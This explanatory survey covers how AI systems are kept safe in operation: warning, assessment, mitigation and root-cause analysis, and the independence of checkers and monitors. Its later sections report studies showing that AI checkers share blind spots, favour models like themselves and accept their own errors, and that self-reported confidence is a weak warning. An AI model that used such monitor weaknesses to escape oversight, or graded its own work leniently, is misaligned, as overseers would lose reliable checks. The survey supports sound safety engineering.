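# Internal and external mechanisms for keeping AI systems safe in operation

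## What the four safety tasks are and where they can be placed

AI systems fly drones, steer cars, write software and advise doctors, and can do harm when they go wrong. A safety mechanism is anything that keeps that harm rare and small while the system is in use. It may be a few lines of code inside the system, a separate computer beside it, a control room or a government inspector. Together, these mechanisms have four tasks: noticing danger (warning), judging how serious it is (assessment), limiting the harm (mitigation) and finding the cause (root-cause analysis). Much of the thinking about who should do these tasks comes from work on aircraft, spacecraft, railways and nuclear plants, and is decades older than today's AI.

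### The four tasks in one flight

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous machine as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. A company's parcel delivery drone fits this description. Its cameras and altimeter sense, a vision model identifies roofs, trees and wires, an AI planner picks the route, and the motors fly it. The vision model and the planner are learned models, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Suppose the vision model misses a power line against a bright sky, and the planner sends the drone down towards it.

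A warning is a signal that the system is in or near a dangerous state, and it has to come early enough for someone to act on it. Its inputs are sensor readings, the planner's outputs or the numbers inside the model, and its output is an alarm, for example that the drone is below its permitted height. How early the warning must come depends on the time to harm, which is the interval between the first detectable sign of danger and the last moment when anyone can prevent the harm. Suppose the drone is 30 metres above the wire when the first sign appears, sinks at 2 metres a second and needs 3 seconds to pull up. It would hit the wire after 15 seconds, so the time to harm is 12 seconds. In a draft handbook on managing faults in spacecraft, NASA (2012) uses a similar measure, "time to criticality", which starts at the failure itself rather than at its first detectable sign.

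Assessment uses the alarm and any information that helps interpret it, such as the height of nearby wires, the number of people below and how often the same alarm has been false. Its output is a judgement of how dangerous the condition is and whether the drone may keep flying. The company makes the same kind of judgement about the whole fleet, but more slowly.

Mitigation is the action that follows. The drone's software can block the descent, land, or hand control to a simple fallback controller that only climbs and hovers. The company can ground every drone with the same planner. Mitigation leaves the system in a safer state and, if the designers planned for it, leaves a record of what happened.

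Root-cause analysis uses that record, the drone, the training data and what staff remember to produce an explanation detailed enough to show what change would prevent a repeat. The explanation might be that the training images included few thin wires against bright sky and that nobody had tested for them. The company can then retrain the vision model, raise the minimum height and set the alarm to sound earlier, so the finding changes the other three tasks.

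Four older terms from safety engineering recur throughout the subject:

- A fault, as NASA defines it, is a physical or logical cause that explains a failure. Here it is the gap in the training images.
- A failure is the unacceptable performance of an intended function. Here the vision model does not report the wire.
- A hazard, for Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. A drone at wire height over gardens is one.
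- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

A system can be hazardous even when nothing in it fails. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) adopts the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A planner that does exactly what its designers asked may still route parcels over a school playground if nobody thought to forbid it.

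### Containing the harm before explaining it

An operator usually limits the harm before looking for the cause, because limiting the harm requires less knowledge. The company can make the drone climb knowing only that something is wrong and that climbing is safe. Its engineers may need days with the logs and the training data to explain the descent, far longer than the 12 seconds available.

Spacecraft engineers turned this order into a design rule. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) builds planetary probes for NASA. Under its practice *Fault Protection* (1995), a probe in trouble normally puts itself into a safe state that it can hold for about two weeks. This gives the controllers on Earth, who always do the diagnosis, time to work out what went wrong. According to Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, this "safe mode" typically switches off nonessential equipment,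 turns the craft to a thermally safe position, sets up radio contact and ends the running sequence of commands.

The lasting repair has to wait for that work. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes the repair of design faults as a staged process in which maintainers may first isolate the fault with a workaround or a patch and remove it later. If the drone company merely restarted its fleet, or guessed at the cause and replaced the altimeters, the next drone to meet a wire against a bright sky would fail in the same way.

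There are exceptions to the order. Some diagnosis has to come before action when the wrong action is itself dangerous. Cutting the motors, for example, is harmless on a landing pad but dangerous over a crowd. During a critical event such as entry into orbit, JPL prioritises finishing the manoeuvre over the spacecraft's own safety. A hasty response can also destroy evidence, so JPL wants the spacecraft to record engineering data before, during and after a fault response, and does not allow the response to overwrite stored diagnostic data.

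The term "root cause" suggests a more definite starting point than an investigation can establish. NASA defines a root cause as the first fault or environmental cause "used to explain" the failure, so the investigator has to choose where the chain of events begins. Dobbe, again following Leveson, warns that explanations by chains of events tend to single out technical faults and operator errors and overlook wider conditions. In the drone's case, those conditions might be delivery targets that left no time for tests.

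### Three positions and two boundaries

Each task can sit in three places. A built-in mechanism is part of the AI system and depends on its model, data or hardware. An in-house mechanism is separate from the system, but the organisation that builds or operates the system runs it. An outside mechanism belongs to a body that neither builds nor operates the system, such as a regulator, an auditor, an accident investigator or a person whom the system has harmed. For the drone, the possibilities include these:

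| Task | Built-in | In-house | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The planner's confidence score drops | A separate height monitor sounds an alarm | A resident reports a low drone |
| Assessment | The planner rates its own route as too risky | A safety team decides whether the fleet may fly | The aviation authority reviews the company's safety case |
| Mitigation | The planner picks a higher route | The control room orders the drone to land | The authority suspends permission to fly |
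| Root-cause analysis | A self-test log points to the vision model | Engineers replay the flight and inspect the training data | An investigator examines the drone and interviews staff |

The words "internal" and "external" mean little until someone states a boundary. Avižienis and colleagues define a system's boundary as the common frontier between the system and its environment, and where to draw it is a choice. The two boundaries that matter most here are the edge of the AI system and the edge of the organisation. Suppose the company runs a second AI model in its data centre to check every route that the planner proposes. That model is external to the drone's AI system but internal to the company. A company that advertises "external monitoring" may mean this second model, its control room or the aviation authority, so a customer cannot tell from the phrase how independent the monitor is.

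Repair can also be internal or external, depending on where the system's boundary is drawn. Avižienis and colleagues say repair requires an agent from outside the system, but they point out that it becomes part of a larger system's fault tolerance once the boundary includes the repairers. Dobbe recommends a boundary wide enough to include the accident conditions that designers have some control over. For the drone, that would include the flight schedule and the training of control room staff as well as the software.

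### Self-tests on one side, separate protection on the other

Built-in mechanisms in aircraft were developed largely to help with repair. In the early 1970s, airlines were wasting workshop labour on equipment that mechanics had removed from aircraft and then found to be in good order. *Avionics Design for Maintainability* (1973) recommended building tests into the equipment to address this. On early digital aircraft, according to the trade magazine Aircraft Commerce, electronic units showed fault messages on their own front panels, and the messages were lost if no mechanic read them in time. Boeing's 757 and 767 were among the company's first aircraft with a central display for these messages. ARINC's *Guidance for Design and Use of Built-In Test Equipment (BITE)* (1988), an airline-industry standard, still gave helping maintenance staff as the primary purpose of self-tests. The tests never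 fully replaced a mechanic's judgement, and *On Board Maintenance Systems* (1994) called them "not infallible", although the maintenance of all modern airplanes relied on them.

Spacecraft also had to rescue themselves, because help from Earth could come too late. Signals from the Cassini probe at Saturn took well over an hour to reach Earth. Morgan explains that a valve that failed to close could have raised the pressure in the probe's tanks to a catastrophic level before anyone on Earth saw the first reading. In November 1990 the onboard computer of Magellan, a probe mapping Venus, found errors in a sequence of commands from the ground. JPL's *Magellan Switches to Safe Mode* (1990) reported that the craft turned off its radar, stopped mapping and went into safe mode. However, JPL did not usually require such protection to cover errors in the design of the craft's own hardware and software.

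A second tradition keeps the protective device separate from the machine that may fail. Railways adopted signalling rules to keep two trains off the same track, and engineers later automated this kind of protection with interlocks, which prevent dangerous combinations of settings. Separation became a legal requirement in the nuclear industry. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), its predecessor asked reactor manufacturers in 1969 to examine their designs for common-mode failures, in which a shared weakness causes several safeguards to fail together. The final General Design Criteria for reactors followed in 1971.

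The NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* (1997) reproduces those criteria. A reactor has a control system, which runs it, and a protection system, which senses accident conditions and starts the safety equipment automatically. The two must be separate enough that the failure of any single control component leaves adequate protection. If the protection system loses power, it must fail into a safe state or another state that its designers have shown to be acceptable. Designers must also vary components and principles of operation as far as practical. The applicant then writes a safety analysis, which staff at the NRC, a separate institution, review. They can demand the design information they need before certification.

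Transport also has outside investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents by air, rail and road. Dobbe compares the NTSB's findings with Tesla's account of a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla car on "Autopilot" hit a truck and the car's driver died. Tesla stated that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, and stressed the driver's duty to stay engaged. The NTSB acknowledged errors by both drivers, but it also found that the car's design had let its driver disengage from driving for long periods and that the automated system could not identify a crossing truck at all. The case illustrates a kind of finding that a manufacturer has little reason to volunteer, though one case does not prove that outside investigators are more accurate.

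### What a learned model changes

Both traditions rely on engineers being able to write down what the monitored part should do. A self-test in a radio compares a voltage with the correct voltage, and a reactor's protection system compares a temperature with a limit. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a learned component has no such complete reference. Its specification is its training data, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. McDermid and colleagues add that designers can define the objectives of many autonomous systems only partly or implicitly. They contrast these systems with London's Docklands Light Railway, an autonomous line where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic.

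The drone's failure to detect wires is therefore closer to a design error than to a broken part. Every copy of the vision model has this flaw, so a second copy on board would miss the same wire. Avižienis and colleagues give the general rule that identical channels can protect against physical faults, assuming hardware components fail independently, but persistent design faults call for channels with separate designs. Engineers have to measure whether two separately trained models fail independently.

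One remedy is a novelty detector, an alarm meant to sound whenever the system meets something unfamiliar. The National Academies recommend one for each learned component, but explain that it will make mistakes because a model learns to represent only the features its training task required. If a new object differs from known ones only in other features, the model represents it as if it were familiar, and no alarm sounds. Engineers can test the detector on objects held back from training, but before deployment they cannot check whether those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones the system will meet in use.

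Testing alone cannot fill the gap either. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a system that has run for *n* hours without a failure has, with no other information, only about a 50–50 chance of running for another *n* hours without one. Commercial aircraft may suffer a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion hours, so a test would have to last about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. Engineers of conventional systems can start from a near-complete understanding of their design. If that makes them 95 per cent confident that it has no relevant faults, then after *n* failure-free hours they can expect about 10*n* more. They may not be able to reach that confidence in a learned model, because its inner workings are opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can analyse.

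How much guards can do depends on what they have to detect. A guard that keeps the drone above 40 metres between landing sites needs only an altimeter, but one that keeps it away from wires has to detect them, which probably takes another learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this difficulty and conclude that designers need both guards around the learned parts and some assurance of the learned parts themselves.

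### Speed and access against independence and authority

A mechanism inside the system is faster and has access to the system's internal state, but one outside it has more independence, the degree to which a checker's failures are unrelated to the failures of what it checks. An outside mechanism may also have authority, if a law or contract lets it stop the system against the operator's wishes.

The drone's planner can react in a fraction of a second and can use numbers that nobody else sees, such as how close the scores of two routes were. But its confidence score depends on the same vision model that missed the wire. The aviation authority does not depend on that model and can ground the fleet, but it may learn of the flight days later and have only the records that the company kept. The company's safety team can read the logs the same day and order a stop, but it shares managers, deadlines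 and often data with the people who built the planner. To reduce this dependence, the National Academies want a separate team to verify learned components, with its own requirements for test data.

Position alone does not guarantee any of these advantages. A separate height guard on board can be as fast as the planner and far more independent of it. An auditor who relies on the company's own test results is less independent than the word "auditor" implies.

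The time available before harm occurs rules out some positions. If that time is 12 seconds, a person in the control room who takes 5 seconds to notice the alarm and 5 to decide has 2 left for the command to reach the drone. An aviation authority could not act on that flight at all. JPL applies the same principle to spacecraft, which respond by themselves only if ground controllers cannot practically do so or if the response cannot wait two weeks.

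## Testing whether a checker is independent of what it checks

People usually establish that a checker is independent by looking at who employs, manages and pays it. The current edition of IEEE 1012, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE (2025), covers verification and validation, the work of confirming that a product meets its requirements and serves its purpose. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), the standard counts this work as independent only if the organisation doing it is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Technical independence means that the checkers did not help build the product and form their own view of the problem. Managerial independence means that they answer to different managers and choose what to examine. Financial independence means that the developer does not control their budget.

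NASA's *SWE-141*, a rule for the agency's larger projects, applies the same three tests. A separate NASA facility, with its own budget and managers, checks the software of all human space flight projects and of any project costing more than $1 billion.

### What separate staff, managers and money leave out

These arrangements protect checkers from pressure. A chapter from the National Academies Press describes independence as a team's freedom to work without interference or restraint. A project manager with a deadline cannot easily overrule checkers whom someone else leads and pays.

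But a checker can be free of pressure and still make the same mistakes as the system. Suppose an outside firm checks the drone company's routes. The firm has its own staff and managers, and the aviation authority pays it. To build its checker, the firm adapts a freely available vision model, which happens to be the one the drone company started from. Both models therefore have the same gap in their training images, and the checker approves the route into the power line even though the firm passes all three tests.

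Ghanem argues that the three tests are indirect measures of a statistical property, which is that the two parties tend not to fail on the same inputs. The tests stop working when both parties use the same model, or different models with much the same training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case among 71 language models that answered the same multiple-choice questions. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A customer who used one to check the other would have had little independence between them, despite using two suppliers.

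### How errors get past a checker

The statistical property has a simple formula. Suppose that, on a given input, the system errs with probability *b* and the checker misses the error with probability *t*. If chance alone decides each outcome once the input is fixed, the probability that the system errs and the checker misses it is *b* · *t*. The overall escape rate, written E[*b*·*t*], is the average of this product over all inputs the system meets in use, weighted by how often each occurs.

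An engineer who assumes independence would instead multiply the two average rates, E[*b*] · E[*t*]. The gap between the two figures is the covariance, a measure of whether *b* and *t* rise and fall together:

Cov(*b*,*t*) = E[(*b* − E[*b*]) · (*t* − E[*t*])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms: E[*b*·*t*], then −E[*b*]·E[*t*] twice, then +E[*b*]·E[*t*]. One of the negative terms cancels the positive one, which leaves Cov(*b*,*t*) = E[*b*·*t*] − E[*b*]·E[*t*]. Rearranged, this is the escape probability in Ghanem's model:

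E[*b*·*t*] = E[*b*] · E[*t*] + Cov(*b*,*t*)

The covariance is positive if the checker does worse than usual on the same inputs as the system. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee introduced this approach in 1985 for programs that separate teams write to one specification. They showed that the teams' programs will fail together more often than if their failures were independent, even if the teams never speak, because some inputs are hard for everyone. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller added that the covariance can also be negative. Teams that use deliberately different methods may each do best where the other does worst, and such a pair outperforms an independent one.

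Suppose the drone company's planner handles 100,000 scenes, a tenth of which are hard because of glare or thin wires. The table shows how many of the planner's errors get past a checker that has trouble with the same scenes.

| | Hard scenes | Easy scenes | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scenes | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance that the planner errs | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| Planner's errors | 1,100 | 900 | 2,000 |
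| Chance that the checker misses an error | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| Errors that escape | 605 | 45 | 650 |

The checker's miss rate, averaged over all scenes, is 10 per cent. If its misses were independent of the planner's errors, it would miss 200 of the 2,000 errors, or 0.2 per cent of all scenes. It actually misses 650, or 0.65 per cent, and the covariance accounts for the other 0.45 percentage points. More than half of the planner's errors occur in the hard scenes, where the checker's miss rate is highest.

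A cruder checker that misses 20 per cent of errors in every scene, hard or easy, lets through 400 errors, or 0.4 per cent. That is 250 fewer than the other checker lets through, even though the cruder one's average miss rate is twice as high. A company that chose between them on average miss rate alone would pick the wrong one. The cruder checker would remain the better choice until its miss rate reached 32.5 per cent.

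The same arithmetic applies when the company adds a second checker. If the second has the same weaknesses as the first, 335 errors get past both, whereas only 20 would if the two missed errors independently. If the company adds the crude checker instead, 130 errors get past both.

### Estimating the ratio with planted errors

Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio measures this dependence. It is the observed escape rate divided by the rate expected if the checker and the system it checks failed independently, which is 0.65 / 0.2 = 3.25 in the example. A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together. A ratio below 1 means they fail together less often than they would if independent, which is the case Littlewood and Miller described.

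The planner's error rate appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, so the ratio equals the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors (650 of 2,000, or 32.5 per cent) divided by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere (10 per cent). To measure both rates, testers collect outputs from the system and establish, without using the checker, which ones are wrong. They plant, or "seed", other errors that the system had no part in making, and add correct items so that a checker cannot do well by rejecting everything. Then they run the checker on the whole set and compare the two miss rates.

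The ratio depends on where the testers plant the errors, so a published ratio means little unless they say how they chose the scenes. If they spread the errors evenly over the drone's scenes, the checker misses 10 per cent of them and the ratio is 3.25. If they plant errors only in easy scenes, it misses 5 per cent and the ratio doubles to 6.5. If they copy the planner's own mix, with 55 per cent of errors in hard scenes, it misses 32.5 per cent and the ratio falls to 1, although 650 errors still get past the checker. This last method tests only whether the checker misses more of this planner's errors than of other errors in equally hard scenes.

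Small tests also give imprecise estimates. If a checker misses 65 of 200 errors of one kind and 20 of 200 of the other, it misses the first kind 3.25 times as often, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2.0 to 5.2. With only 40 errors of each kind and the same miss rates, the interval is about 1.2 to 9.1. A planner that errs 2 per cent of the time must produce about 10,000 outputs to yield 200 errors, and someone has to know the right answer for each output.

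Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type of error, because a checker may be independent of a system on one type but not on another. Testers should repeat the measurement whenever the model changes, and keep the test set secret so that nobody can tune a system to it. Ghanem proposes the method but has not applied it. Other researchers' experiments mostly measure something close to the ratio.

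### Separate programs that fail on the same inputs

The oldest evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and the majority's output is used. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Without communicating, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in the geometry.

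Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write and test software. They combined 23 models, five agent tools and three programming languages into 69 set-ups and gave each the original specification. Forty-eight of the programs passed the original entry test of 200 cases and were then tested on a million more. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, but only about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. To find the smallest circle around three points, many programs drew the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

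A majority vote still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it that average would be about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. Voting did little about the shared mistakes, and the worst group of three still failed 419 times.

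Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and ran the rest on ordinary and extreme inputs. A single program solved its problem completely 88 per cent of the time, and a vote among five raised this to 91 per cent. That gain was only 44 per cent of what independent failures would have produced, and the share fell to 24 per cent when all five programs came from one model. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted value, where a safety check also matters most.

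### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared each of 130 language models with others of similar ability from different developers. They found that the more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Raw agreement would have been a misleading measure, because two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions. They therefore subtracted the agreement expected by chance and divided the remainder by the largest possible excess over chance. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so shared difficulty does not explain much of the trend.

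Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model scored 41 per cent and the larger one 51 per cent.

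Kim and colleagues reached a similar result with another measure. Among the 71 models that included the Google and Writer pair, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

Nogueira and colleagues found that strong models' failures resembled those of the other models less than weak models' failures did. This may be compatible with Goel and colleagues' finding, though it seems to contradict it, because a strong model may well fail differently from a weak one but much like another strong one. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability, while Nogueira and colleagues compared each model with all the others, including much weaker ones. The least similar pair in the Nogueira study was a model that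 solved 80 per cent of its problems and one that solved 45 per cent.

The evidence on newer models is less clear. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of other systems' work. On average, their errors overlapped by 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on coding tasks. This counts against all leading models sharing one set of blind spots, but it does not establish independence. If the overlap is the number of shared errors divided by all the errors that either checker makes, two independent checkers would overlap by about 5 per cent if each were wrong 10 per cent of the time, and by about 18 per cent if each were wrong 30 per cent of the time.

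The opposite mistake is to infer a shared flaw from errors that are correlated for another reason. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some of that correlation comes from the events themselves. Any two sensible forecasters who give an event a 10 per cent chance will both be badly wrong if it happens, even if they share no flaw.

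### Experiments on the checkers themselves

Two models that give similar answers will not necessarily overlook the same errors when they check. The closest thing to a direct measurement of the ratio is in *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The study gave six small models questions about medical images, then had each model judge the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had produced them. Each model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers. After adjustment for lenient checkers and unusually plausible errors, the odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the checker had produced the answer itself.

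Odds ratios make a difference look larger than ratios of miss rates do. If a checker accepts 60 per cent of other models' errors, and its odds of accepting its own are 2.32 to 8.53 times as high, then it accepts about 78 to 93 per cent of its own. That is a coincident-failure ratio of only 1.3 to 1.5. The ratio could not exceed 1.67 in this case, because a checker cannot miss more than 100 per cent of errors. A checker that misses many errors from every model can therefore have a low ratio, so a buyer also needs to know the miss rate.

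The models' second attempts were not independent of their first. When Jin and colleagues had them solve the questions again without seeing the first answer, the new answer matched the original error, or was compatible with it, in 79 per cent of cases.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, from mathematics to general knowledge. It measured how much a checker raised the share of correct answers by filtering out answers it rejected. Checkers from a different model family helped most, and models that checked their own answers helped least. Models that were better at the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

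A different model may help because it is better. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one Opus 4.6 review plus one by GPT-5.4, from another developer, found 56.7 per cent. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from a third developer did no better than the original model. The study is small, but it illustrates why a test should vary the checker's ability and its origin separately.

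### What restores independence, and how far

The simplest remedy is a checker with a different lineage, one that shares neither a base model nor a teacher model with the system it checks. Experiments by Lu, Nogueira and their colleagues suggest that this helps, but a different supplier's name is weak evidence of a different lineage. Among Kim and colleagues' 71 models, those from the same company agreed on their errors only 2.2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy. Ron and colleagues tested pairs of programs from different agent tools on a million inputs. In 87 of the 158 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. Even models with different lineages have training data in common, because most developers use much the same public text and code.

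Deterministic tools avoid that source because they apply fixed rules and do not learn from examples. A memory sanitiser, for example, stops a program that reads memory it should not, however natural the code looks to a language model. Ghanem prefers such tools wherever they exist but considers limited coverage their weakness. A tool that detects bad memory access will not detect that a program shows one patient's records to another.

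The simple guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend have the same limit. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) points out that a learned function's output can stay within a fixed range and still be unsafe in its setting, and that a more elaborate monitor is harder to verify.

An automatic checker can also repeat the same mistake. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined a checker of mathematical answers on batches of eight attempts by one small model at the same question. The checker's errors within a batch had a correlation of 0.53, so eight attempts gave as much information about those errors as about 1.7 independent attempts (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53)). The errors clustered in answers that contained fractions, roots or intervals, so more attempts in the same notation would not have averaged them out.

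Formal proof is the strongest method within its scope. It shows mathematically that a program does what a precise specification requires, without relying on anyone's intuition about the code. Ghanem's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose proof still rests on assumptions about the hardware, the start-up code and the compiler that translates the program for the machine. A proof also cannot reveal that the specification is wrong. If the drone's specification requires 10 metres of clearance from buildings but omits wires, a drone could be proven to meet it and still fly into a wire.

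Models now write such specifications too, and two versions can contain the same error. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested whether it helps for a model to write each specification in two different formal languages. When both versions were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 21.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25.2 per cent when both were in one language. On a second set of problems, using two languages lowered the figure from 10.1 to 5.7 per cent. An automatic comparison cannot detect these shared errors, because the two versions agree.

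People can question the specification, and they learn differently from models. But people share blind spots too. Knight and Leveson's human programmers made mistakes with geometry, as did the coding agents 40 years later. Ghanem accepts that people are not independent of one another, but argues that the relevant covariance is between a particular reviewer and a particular system. For instance, altered images that reliably fool learned classifiers affect people only under severe time pressure, and then much less. This argument is reasonable, but it means that human independence should be measured rather than assumed. Models learn largely from human writing, so they may well inherit some human mistakes.

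A reviewer can also easily lose their independence. Ghanem cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Someone who reads the machine's verdict first may adopt its assumptions along with its conclusion. Reviewers can counter this by recording their own judgement before they see the machine's, and an earlier study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs of this kind reduce over-reliance. Ghanem predicts that the order will affect the coincident-failure ratio, but nobody has tested this yet. The method also takes longer because the reviewer has to do the whole job unaided, so the drone company could use it to approve a new planner, but not to stop a descent with 12 seconds left.

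## Warning: what a system can report about itself and what others must detect

Warning depends more on the observer's position than the other three safety tasks do. A drone's sensors can detect a falling battery voltage well before anyone on the ground could notice a problem. But if the drone flies too low over a garden, that may be obvious to a resident even while all its instruments read normal.

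### Hardware and sensor checks

The simplest built-in warnings compare a measurement with a limit that engineers set in advance, such as the lowest safe battery voltage or the maximum acceptable age of an altimeter reading. The drone can run these checks many times a second without sending data elsewhere. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, recommends that every sensor report its health, its uncertainty, and the age and origin of its data with each reading. Age matters because a correct command can still be unsafe if the drone carries it out too late.

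Such checks catch a loose cable at once but can miss slow drift. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a drifting sensor can keep producing plausible values while its accuracy and the safety margin shrink. Suppose the drone's altimeter drifts over several months until it reads 10 metres too high. Every reading is still in the normal range, so no check fails. A second altimeter helps only if it does not drift for the same reason, and the survey lists clocks, power supplies, processors and calibration among the things that seemingly separate sensors share. Comparing the altimeter's reading with something outside the drone, such as the known height of its landing pad, would reveal the error after one flight.

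A self-test also needs a working processor. If the drone's computer freezes, it cannot send an alarm, so the control room can find out only by noticing that the drone has gone silent.

### Uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

An uncertainty estimate is a number for how likely a system's output is to be wrong. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) uses such estimates to navigate a simulated drone around no-fly zones. The software combines the drone's measured acceleration, its planned movement and photographs of the ground into a probability for each possible location, and projects these probabilities forward. If the drone is very unlikely to enter a forbidden zone, it flies on. If the risk is unclear, the software uses scarce power for a satellite fix or another photograph. If too little power is left for that, it raises an alert. Someone on the ground with a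 radar could see where the drone is, but not that its navigation software assigns equal probability to two distant places.

This signal fails when the system is confidently wrong. The vision model that misses the power line may assign a high probability to clear sky. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is meant to catch such mistakes, but the National Academies warned that it can miss new objects too. Information about uncertainty can also be lost between components. If the vision model sends the planner only its best guess, the planner receives no signal to slow down in doubtful cases.

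For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the probability it gives to each word or part of a word as it writes. *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, found that these probabilities do not reliably predict whether an agent will fail at its task. A model can give every next word a very high probability while following a wrong plan.

Engineers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already done most of it. But *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that activations contain no information beyond the model's full input, since the model computes them from it. An outsider with the complete input and a copy of the model could calculate the same numbers. The advantage of a built-in probe is therefore practical,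 because few outsiders have either the complete input or a copy of the model.

### Stated confidence during and after a task

A language model can also describe its own work in words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites research on introspection as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves and that their self-reports are causally linked to their internal states. Golchin and Wetter (2026) still consider this ability unreliable in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*. A self-report is useful as a warning only if it changes when something goes wrong.

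In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) tested this on four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models worked through mathematics problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. From 15,200 attempts, Theron kept problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, to find the first wrong step. This left 2,017 attempts with an error. The models' average confidence at the wrong step ranged from 95.3 to 99.9 per cent. Confidence fell by 10 points or more in 8.7 per cent of the Llama model's errors and in at most 1.6 per cent of the other models'.

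A common measure of such signals is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. After adjusting for errors being more common late in a solution, Theron found AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.56.

The models did respond to doubt from an outside source. Theron cut each solution off at the step containing the error, replaced the stated confidence with either 10 or 95 per cent, and let the model continue. The share of correct final answers was 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points higher with 10 per cent than with 95. These models mainly lacked a way to detect the error, although most attempts still failed even with the low figure.

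False warnings, however, reduced accuracy. When Theron put the low confidence figure after a correct step and told the Llama model to re-examine low-confidence work, the model's share of correct answers fell by 22.8 percentage points. The same warning after a wrong step raised it by 15.9 points. If a fraction *p* of warnings are real, the average gain per warning is 15.9*p* − 22.8(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8), or 59 per cent. Across the four models and two sets of instructions, this break-even point ranged from about 21 to 81 per cent.

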